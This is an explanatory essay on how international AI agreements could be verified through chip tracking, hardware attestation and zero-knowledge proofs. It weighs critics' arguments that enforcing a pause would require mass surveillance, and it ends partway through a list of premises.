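# Can AI Agreements Be Verified Without Mass Surveillance? Privacy-Preserving Proposals and Their Critics

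## What an AI agreement would have to check, and the basic tools

Can a state show that it is complying with an international AI agreement without giving up its citizens' privacy or its own secrets? No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, with rules ranging from compulsory safety tests to a halt in training more powerful systems. All of them depend on verification, which is any process one party uses to find out whether another is complying. Some critics argue that verifying an AI agreement would require a police state.

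AI companies have begun to ask for verification tools. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware firm building a prototype checking system, cites the request in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The post lists some claims that a checker might want to confirm: that a group of computers only runs finished models and trains none, that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other authors, also discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Concrete claims help protect privacy because a checker needs far less access to answer one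 yes-or-no question than to find out what a company is doing in general.

### Why the proposals focus on chips

An AI model has three main ingredients: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the computing work itself). Compute is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would reach the EU threshold in about a month.

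Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts a model's behaviour after the main run. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. An agreement can restrict one without restricting the other. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) contrasts two designs. The first checks that chips do only inference, which could support a worldwide pause on training. The second checks that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but lets some training continue. The balance of compute is also shifting toward inference, because newer "reasoning" models do much more of their computing at that stage.

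Of the three ingredients, compute is the easiest to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) attributes this to three properties. Compute is detectable, because big training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can block access to advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a small storage device, and it is very hard to prove that nobody has copied them.

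A verifier could track electricity instead, but it would then also be monitoring everything else people use electricity for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US think tank RAND, concludes from this comparison that verifiers can account for AI compute less intrusively than for power or algorithms. It also limits its scope to activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, which leaves out home computers, ordinary university clusters and nearly every small business. The paper acknowledges that this limit has a drawback, since someone may not need thousands of chips to do harm with a powerful model that already exists.

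The production and ownership of AI chips are concentrated, which also helps verification because a regime could begin with a few factories and a few dozen large owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the supply chain depends on: the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

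Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU and the United States, and the voluntary system in Britain, have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. The US government revoked its rule in January 2025.

### The four checks

Writers on verification borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party showing that it complies, such as a company or a government. The verifier is the party checking, such as a rival government or an international agency. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme adapted from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Provers first declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The owner and the user are often different companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at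 the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip), out of some 16 million in operation worldwide.

The verifier then has to establish four things:

1. The declared computations are what their owner says they are. A prover might report a small training run when its chips in fact carried out a large one.
2. The declared computations obeyed the rules. A perfectly honest report can describe a violation, such as a training set with forbidden biological data in it, or a model released without the approval it needed.
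3. The known data centres did nothing else. A prover might report half of what its chips did, truthfully, and leave out the rest.
4. No hidden data centres exist. This includes large numbers of chips that one owner has spread over many small sites.

The list is complete in a strict sense, because every large computation is either declared or undeclared, and an undeclared one must take place at a site the verifier either knows or does not know. If all four statements are true, no large violation is possible. A prover could still commit a smaller violation in two places at once. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a margin, for instance by running each check at half the size the agreement prohibits.

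A verification regime is about as good as its weakest check, because a government set on cheating will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the regime would detect a false report nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the government will build the hidden data centre, and its risk of discovery will be three in ten however good the other checks are.

Ruling out hidden sites is an old problem in verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that a state can prove it has something by producing it, but proving it has no secret facility may take an enormous amount of evidence. The finite number of chips helps, because every chip whose location and use are known leaves one fewer that could be used for something forbidden.

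Outside researchers working largely with public records can already do much of that accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million could be attributed only to China in general, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Inspectors with a legal right to sales ledgers should do better, but the gap is still large compared with a threshold of a few thousand chips. Even 300,000 chips without a known owner would fill thirty clusters of 10,000.

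Technical researchers who have taken up the four-part scheme usually work on part of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a design for recording the data traffic of a group of AI chips. It addresses the accuracy of declared work and the search for undeclared work at known sites, but does not cover hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise found that, across eight policy proposals, facilities already under supervision received more attention than finding the others.

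### Whose privacy?

People on both sides of this debate use "privacy" for at least three different things.

The public's privacy is that of individuals whose personal details are in training data, who share personal problems with chatbots, or whom a verifier might question or watch. The developer's privacy is the commercial confidentiality of its model weights, code and data. The state's privacy covers what its armed forces and intelligence services do with AI, and where.

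Harack and colleagues concentrate on the state's secrets, and reason that methods good enough to reassure an intelligence agency could likely protect commercial and personal information in most cases. That seems right for information inside a data centre, but the argument is weaker for methods that gather information about people. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring is surveillance of individuals, even if it reveals no model weights or military secrets.

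A register of chip locations is the opposite case. It contains no chatbot conversations or company code, but a rival could use it as a list of targets. The two main reports differ somewhat on how sensitive this information is. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces which depend on AI chips will refuse to disclose the location of every chip, and they look for ways to monitor hardware without locating it. Disclosing commercial sites is less of a worry because satellites can already identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

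Checks on inference can affect all three kinds of privacy at once. The declarations that Baker and colleagues envision would include the developer's weights and usage data, which means what people asked a model and what it answered. They want provers to submit this information through technology that hides it from people and releases little more than a verdict. If it works, the technology keeps the conversations from the foreign verifier and the weights from competitors. But it does not by itself limit what a government may check the data for, and a rule about what people say to chatbots would intrude on the public even if no official read the conversations.

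States have abandoned treaty verification before, partly to protect secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues say one main reason is that effective checks would have required collecting information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

### Commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

With cryptography, people can now answer a narrow question about secret material without handing the material over. The basic tools are commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs.

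A commitment fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Suppose a developer finishes a training run today and wants to keep the record secret for now. The developer runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string as the file's fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the fingerprint or construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Next year the developer shows the file to a checker, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If the two match, the developer has not changed even one character of the file since publishing the fingerprint.

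A fingerprint can reveal a file's content if that content is easy to guess. If a file could only contain "yes" or "no", an outsider could compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and keeps that number secret too.

A developer can open a file for inspection without handing it over. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, an example of what other writers call a trusted cluster. Code that both sides have read would examine the file there and release only the result. A commitment cannot show that the file was true in the first place, because a developer can commit to a false one.

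Attestation addresses that weakness by having the hardware produce the statement. The manufacturer gives a chip a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and publishes a matching public key. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this chip signed this message. In one example from Baker and colleagues, a chip signs a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. The certificate can identify all three by their fingerprints, so the verifier learns how the model was produced without seeing the model, the code or the data. The certificate is reliable only if the key has stayed secret and the chip works as its maker promised.

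Some AI chips on sale already combine attestation with a sealed area for code and data, a feature called confidential computing. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code together and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. This kept each side's information private from the other, which is useful because verifiers have secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it for state secrets because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

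A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, a prover has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and the checker cannot tell red from green. The prover wants to show that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The checker holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, either swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether the balls were swapped. If they were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the checker is almost certain that the colours differ, but still does not know which ball is red.

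Software can do the same with a statement about a model, for instance that the model with a given published fingerprint scored above the pass mark on an agreed test. The checker sees neither the weights nor the answers, and does not need to trust the developer's chips, because the assurance comes from the mathematics. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a workshop in May 2026 attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers. Its programme included zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and several methods based on physical measurement or repeated computation.

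These tools help mainly with the first two checks, the accuracy of declarations and compliance with the rules. With further equipment, they can help show that known data centres did no undeclared work. They are almost useless for detecting undeclared data centres, because even a flawless proof about one training run contains no information about a run in another building. To find those data centres, the verifier needs sales records, satellite images, inspectors or informants, and these methods are the most likely to affect the public's privacy.

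The tools are not ready for a treaty either. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include chips that meter their own computing and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry the new features. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices that engineers could add beside existing chips, and think that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The blogger David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that, in the meantime, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and sending inspectors, and that the newer tools would allow the data centres to switch back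 on.

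## The objection that enforcement would need a police state

The fullest statement of the police-state objection comes from a debate on pausing AI that the Effective Altruism Forum hosted in September 2023. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry that AI could destroy humanity. Earlier that year, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, including the critics of a pause.

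Alexander reports rough agreement that governments would enforce a pause at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them and applying the usual diplomatic pressure. The critics knew about this approach, but worried about what it would become if it had to last.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, wrote only about indefinite pauses, which he defined as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of such restrictions at 10% to 50%. He was quite uncertain about brief pauses and left them to other writers, but he thought a brief pause could easily become a long one. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 grew into a complete phase-out. Barnett expected governments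 to keep extending an AI pause because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

Barnett thought that a country that broke a worldwide pause and developed AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, because AI can stand in for human workers. He compared the problem to tax havens. Governments share a strong interest in a minimum tax on capital and have tried several times to agree on one, but havens persist because each of them profits from undercutting everyone else. The reward for breaking an AI pause would be far larger. Barnett concluded that a long pause would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

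Meanwhile, AI gets cheaper to build. Barnett took the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and inferred that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. That matches a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and a thousand H100s could do the work in about a month. In 2023 that much compute cost around $1 million, which developers could easily afford, but their algorithms were not good enough to produce a human-level AI with it. Barnett was therefore estimating how low the cost could eventually fall, without predicting when. He thought it might fall lower still, since evolution did not select for the cheapest design. He also noted that people could copy a finished model cheaply, and perhaps run it on a consumer device.

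Two trends push the cost down. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. In Barnett's example, an international ban raises the price of hardware by 1,000%, and this trend alone would cancel that increase in about seven to ten years. Algorithms may improve even faster. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision had halved roughly every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years.

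Both trends come from a period when companies and researchers were free to pursue them, and a serious pause would presumably slow them. Barnett doubted that it would slow algorithmic progress much unless governments went a lot further. He argued that this progress comes mostly from small experiments and ideas posted online, so stopping it would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what most people regard as free speech. His argument depends heavily on this step, because a treaty that covers only large data centres restricts a limited number of companies. If the treaty also has to stop any small team with $1 million, and stop researchers from publishing the ideas the team needs, it restricts a large share of the people who work with computers.

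Barnett wrote that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, but he acknowledged that this was uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agreed that a police state would be preferable to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that one was imminent. He was more sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems.

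Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties fail because countries do not sign them or because the treaties do not work, and that the public would stop supporting an AI ban once it threatened their laptops. He added that California has more or less banned building houses without becoming a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible. Barnett replied by email that a ban on AI, unlike a ban on housing, cannot have exceptions, because banning AI in the United States is not enough if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Barnett's objection seems right for a pause meant to keep dangerous AI from existing anywhere, but less so for one that only has to delay it.

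### The freedom tag

To illustrate what a world government might do, Barnett quoted a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

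Barnett left out the end of the passage, where Bostrom describes the system's privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. These protections make the tag a privacy-preserving system of a kind, since the officers learn very little about most people, but everyone is still under surveillance. An answer to the police-state objection therefore depends on whom the verifier watches as well as how much it learns.

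Bostrom's tag is a response to technologies so destructive and easy to use that one person could destroy a city with materials found everywhere. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. When a threat depends on scarce materials, he thinks restricting access to them can work very well. He took no position on whether more surveillance would be a good idea overall.

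The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* likewise attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and adds that even these controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced AI chips are now much more like enriched uranium than like glass, because so few factories can make them. Bostrom's vignette would fairly describe enforcing an AI pause only if dangerous AI one day needs nothing more than ordinary computers.

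### Belrose's estimate

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) makes two objections to a pause. Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, thought a global pause very unlikely because each country could gain so much by staying out, and she thought a pause in only some countries would drive research underground or abroad. She also thought that if a global pause did happen, the government enforcing it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. So many readers misunderstood this that she added a note at the top of the post explaining that she held both views. Together, the objections present supporters of a pause with a dilemma, because stronger enforcement makes a pause more likely to hold but also gives the enforcer more power.

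In the comments under her post, Belrose estimated on 21 September 2023 that if efforts to stop dangerous models through international regulation worked, the chance of tyranny would be roughly 30–40%. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at only 1–2%, so tyranny was by far the larger risk in her calculation. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is much more likely could accept her figure for tyranny and still want a pause.

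David Manheim, another participant, objected that it was unclear what "working" meant. He asked whether Belrose was imagining a new world body with military powers that could halt chip production, or a standard treaty with inspections by several parties. Belrose replied that her figure allowed for both, but that a successful pause would very likely need global governance, and that most of the risk came from that. Suppose, for illustration, that she thought a successful pause had an 80% chance of involving global governance, and saw no risk of tyranny from a standard treaty. An overall figure of 35% would then imply a risk of about 44% under global governance. Her estimate therefore depends heavily on a prior judgement about what enforcement would take, and does not show how dangerous an inspection treaty would be if one turned out to be enough.

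### Pope on centralisation

Belrose's post mostly referred readers to Barnett and to Quintin Pope, then at Oregon State University, for the argument that enforcement would lead to tyranny. Pope's essay supports her only in part. He mainly claimed that AI tends to concentrate power even if governments do nothing. He reasoned that developers control an AI's training and everything it perceives, which no employer or government can do with a person, and that the most capable systems go to whoever can pay for the most compute. Rich and powerful organisations will therefore be able to buy extremely loyal intelligence directly. Pope thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already good enough to search written or transcribed conversations for forbidden opinions, and that a censor would find it harder to collect all the conversations.

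This makes the regime Barnett feared cheaper to run. But governments will have the same tools whether or not they agree to a pause, so the lower cost is hardly an argument against a pause in particular.

Pope said he did not want to use authoritarianism as an argument against all regulation. He thought a pause that applied equally to all the leading AI companies would very likely reduce centralisation, because others could catch up, while a pause for half of them would let the rest pull further ahead. He was alarmed by the idea of a government panel with wide discretion to approve or reject each new use of AI. The panel could veto anything it disliked, political factions would fight to control it, and it would have a strong institutional incentive never to accept that anyone had solved the alignment problem. Pope wanted such a panel to consider only specific safety concerns, with narrow definitions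 and the most objective measures available.

### Oppressive from the start, or later on

These arguments contain two different objections. One is that enforcing an AI agreement would be oppressive from the first day. The other is that enforcement could be tolerable at first but become oppressive as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that control over the world's compute supply would count as draconian in any other context, and that whoever exercised it would necessarily have great power. This would be true even if nobody could ever train a dangerous model on a laptop. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that states will not be eager to let other states inspect their advanced software and hardware. That objection is more about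 whether a pause will happen than whether it would lead to tyranny.

Monitoring data centres answers much of the immediate objection because the verifier watches the large owners of AI chips and leaves nearly everyone else's computers alone. Some of the objection remains, since an agency that can order any large data centre to shut down has a lot of power over its owner, even if it never monitors a private citizen.

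Data-centre monitoring is a much weaker answer to the delayed objection. A hundred H100s could finish Barnett's $1 million training run in nine or ten months. A regime like the one Baker and colleagues describe, designed to find thousands of chips working for several months, could miss it. The problem also grows with time. Suppose that a dangerous training run now needs 10,000 H100s for a month, and that the compute required halves every nine months, as in the estimate Barnett cited for computer vision. The same run would need 1,000 chips after two and a half years, 100 after five years and a single chip after ten. The rate for dangerous AI is uncertain, and a pause might well slow it. But if the decline continues at all, a verifier who starts with large data centres will eventually have to search offices and homes.

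Governments could also give up at that point. Alexander describes the choice as banning ever more ordinary computers or accepting that AI will happen, and he expects that governments will not be willing to impose the bans. So falling compute needs lead to a police state only if governments insist on continuing the pause. In a 2026 working paper on the best timing for superintelligence, Bostrom lists both possibilities among the ways a pause could backfire. The control apparatus could push the future in a totalitarian direction, or the pause could last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them.

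Writers who worry about losing control over the spread of AI disagree about how to respond. Peter Barnett (2026), who is not the Barnett of the 2023 debate, warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, and recommends fairly cheap steps now to preserve it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, prefers to use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to prepare for it, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop its spread.

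The objection that enforcement would eventually need a police state is also weaker against a short agreement. Bostrom mentions a limited option in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to verify that their biggest AI centres are idle. Matthew Barnett's argument about policing small teams over several decades hardly applies to such a pause, though his warning that governments tend to extend temporary pauses is still relevant.

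## The reply that inspectors can watch chips instead of people

The usual reply to the police-state objection is slightly older than the Effective Altruism Forum debate. In the summer of 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a passage headed "No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State". He was answering claims that controls on AI chips would amount to a global surveillance state or violate the US Constitution's limits on government searches.

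Mowshowitz argued that few products are easier to regulate than advanced chips, because nothing else is as hard to manufacture and the supply chain runs through several bottlenecks on several continents. Governments could track the chips with the technology already in every smartphone. He thought it would be easy to build a system that revealed where chips were only when enough of them were in one place to break the rules. To shut down an illegal cluster, the police could get a warrant as they do now, and they would have time because training a powerful model takes more than a few hours.

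Mowshowitz also considered a stricter proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to confine such chips to registered data centres. Mowshowitz thought this was worse for privacy, but that an absolute rule might be easier to enforce and so require less surveillance of other kinds.

He conceded that enforcing the rules on countries that had not agreed to them would be a real break with current practice. He also conceded that in a few decades, governments might have to choose between restricting ordinary computers and letting anyone in the world train a human-level AI. His reply therefore addresses the claim that enforcement would be oppressive from the start, but leaves open whether it would become so later.

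Mowshowitz cited a paper by Yonadav Shavit as evidence that inspectors could detect large training runs without intruding on users' privacy. In the same post, he said he could not evaluate such technical claims himself.

### From Shavit's paper to the 2025 reports

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips save occasional traces of their work, which inspectors would compare with the developer's records. Governments would track who has the chips. They could use the system to enforce rules on their own companies or to check on each other. Developers would keep their models, data and training settings confidential. The system would exclude personal computers, because Shavit considered policing them ethically unacceptable. It could not detect small training runs, which he considered a partial safeguard in case an authoritarian government operated it.

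Shavit also argued that verification could replace harsher rules. Harmless and harmful training runs use the same hardware, so a government that cannot tell them apart may block both. The United States did something like this in October 2022, when it stopped sales of high-performance chips to China, partly because it feared weapons development and human rights abuses. If the two governments could agree on permitted uses and check them, Chinese companies might be able to buy the chips again. Baker and colleagues make a similar case about US export controls covering more than a dozen countries.

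Shavit described his proposal as a set of open problems and said it might need to change if nobody could solve them. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system required, and governments might be unable to find them.

A more ambitious version appeared in August 2024 on the website of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo, proposes putting a tamper-resistant device beside each AI chip to check the chip's use against agreed rules. According to the memo, governments would not need a central chip register, location tracking or human inspectors because the check would happen inside the machine. It projected that prototypes could be ready by the end of 2025 with a concerted effort.

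Less than a year after the promise to do without a register, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expected that an international body would have to monitor chip factories and keep a database of all powerful AI chips. A flexHEG can verify how the chip beside it is used, but it cannot detect a warehouse full of chips without one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, added security cameras and resident foreign observers in the factories, background checks on the staff, and intelligence agencies searching for violations. Most people would never encounter these measures, but they go well beyond attaching a device to a chip.

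Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. They argue that no such system will exist unless major governments come to believe that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that those governments would then impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs would make that oversight more private. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects oversight, but it gives no reason to want it, and Matthew Barnett advised governments not to attempt a long pause at all. Supporters of a pause took up the device too, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists flexHEGs among the possible ways to enforce one.

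The two main reports on verification followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Three monitor hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. So half the layers in the most detailed scheme for watching chips get their information from people, and those layers could start soonest. The hardware layers can probably be evaded until engineers solve a long list of problems. Interviewing staff at a few dozen companies would intrude on far fewer people than Bostrom's freedom tag, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse any improved lie detectors used in the interviews.

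Harack and colleagues consider a harder case, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. Even then, they conclude that verification on a very large scale could protect everyone's privacy and security, though they judge that rules for data centres cannot be verified today.

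An essay from the US think tank IFP makes the case that deals most directly with surveillance, and refers readers to the flexHEG reports for technical detail. It argues that policymakers must currently either forgo oversight and risk misuse, or impose intrusive oversight and sacrifice privacy. Hardware checks would let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing the model to an auditor. The essay compares this to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. It proposes a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to produce technology that industry would then finish developing.

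### Private from whom?

These proposals all promise privacy, but they differ in what they would protect and from whom.

| Proposal | What stays private | From whom | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Models, training data and settings | Government inspectors, domestic or foreign | Rule-breaking at home and distrust between states |
| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* | Training data and methods | Anyone outside the machine | Distrust between rivals |
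| Petrie and colleagues | Exact compute totals and other technical details | Rival states | Distrust between states |
| Baker and colleagues | Company secrets, state secrets and personal data | Anyone without authorised access, especially thieves | Distrust between states |
| Harack and colleagues | Personal, corporate and state secrets | The other parties to the agreement | Distrust between states |
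| IFP | Model weights, training data and methods | Outside auditors and governments | The choice between no oversight and intrusive oversight |

Only Mowshowitz and the IFP essay start from the fear of surveillance. Shavit mentions government overreach, as do Baker and colleagues, but mainly as a risk that their focus on large-scale computing helps to limit. Most of this work instead addresses the problem that the United States and China will not restrain themselves unless each can check on the other.

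A system that hides an American company's secrets from Chinese inspectors does not necessarily hide them from the American government. The same tools could do both, since a check that releases only a yes or no reveals equally little to every government. But engineers worried about a rival state will concentrate on stopping that state from cheating. To guard against their own government, they would also have to stop it from adding new questions later.

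### MIRI's draft treaty

The most complete treaty based on this reply is a draft that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress towards AI that is much better than humans at every mental task, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that administers it.

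The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Matthew Barnett gives the same figure for the compute that might eventually be enough for a human-level AI. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For existing models, the draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level of training, so a small cluster outside the system could not do much forbidden training. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own that many chips. It would still cover some owners whom Baker and colleagues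 would leave alone, because their scope starts at thousands of chips. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them with serial numbers and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, much as customers of cloud companies already do. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

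The draft gives up much of the secrecy that the other proposals promise. Before a monitored training run, the developer must submit all its code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in person, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. Inspectors may not carry data away, and a log records who has looked at what. But these safeguards are rules about how officials behave, like those any regulator might have. Scher and colleagues do not think remote checks are secure enough yet. They expect it to take another two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a competent state, and would rely on inspectors in the meantime.

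The draft's limits on research rely least on watching chips. They cover work on more capable general-purpose AI, cheaper training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring. The rest would be banned, along with teaching, funding or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To enforce the limits, governments would interview some researchers and track where they work.

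Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way around it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is close to Matthew Barnett's argument that a lasting pause must also suppress ideas, but Barnett expected a worldwide police effort against ordinary speech, while Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The US Supreme Court has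 never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

They admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", since a government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think having no agreement would be worse, because they expect that a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would give governments time to prepare. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, but this is unlikely to reassure people who object to surveillance.

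The comparison applies only if the superintelligence obeys its owners, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely with present methods. They accept the authoritarian risk mainly because of the danger of extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who, like Belrose, puts the chance at 1–2% has to decide whether a few people with a superintelligence would be more dangerous than governments with the power to stop everyone else from building one.

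### Four premises

The reply depends on four premises:

1. Chips are countable. Governments can find nearly all the AI chips that matter and keep track of new ones. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the count fails, inspectors have to search more buildings and question more people.
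2. Their use is checkable. Inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they cannot, MIRI's draft would switch the chips off, so the immediate cost is the loss of useful AI services.
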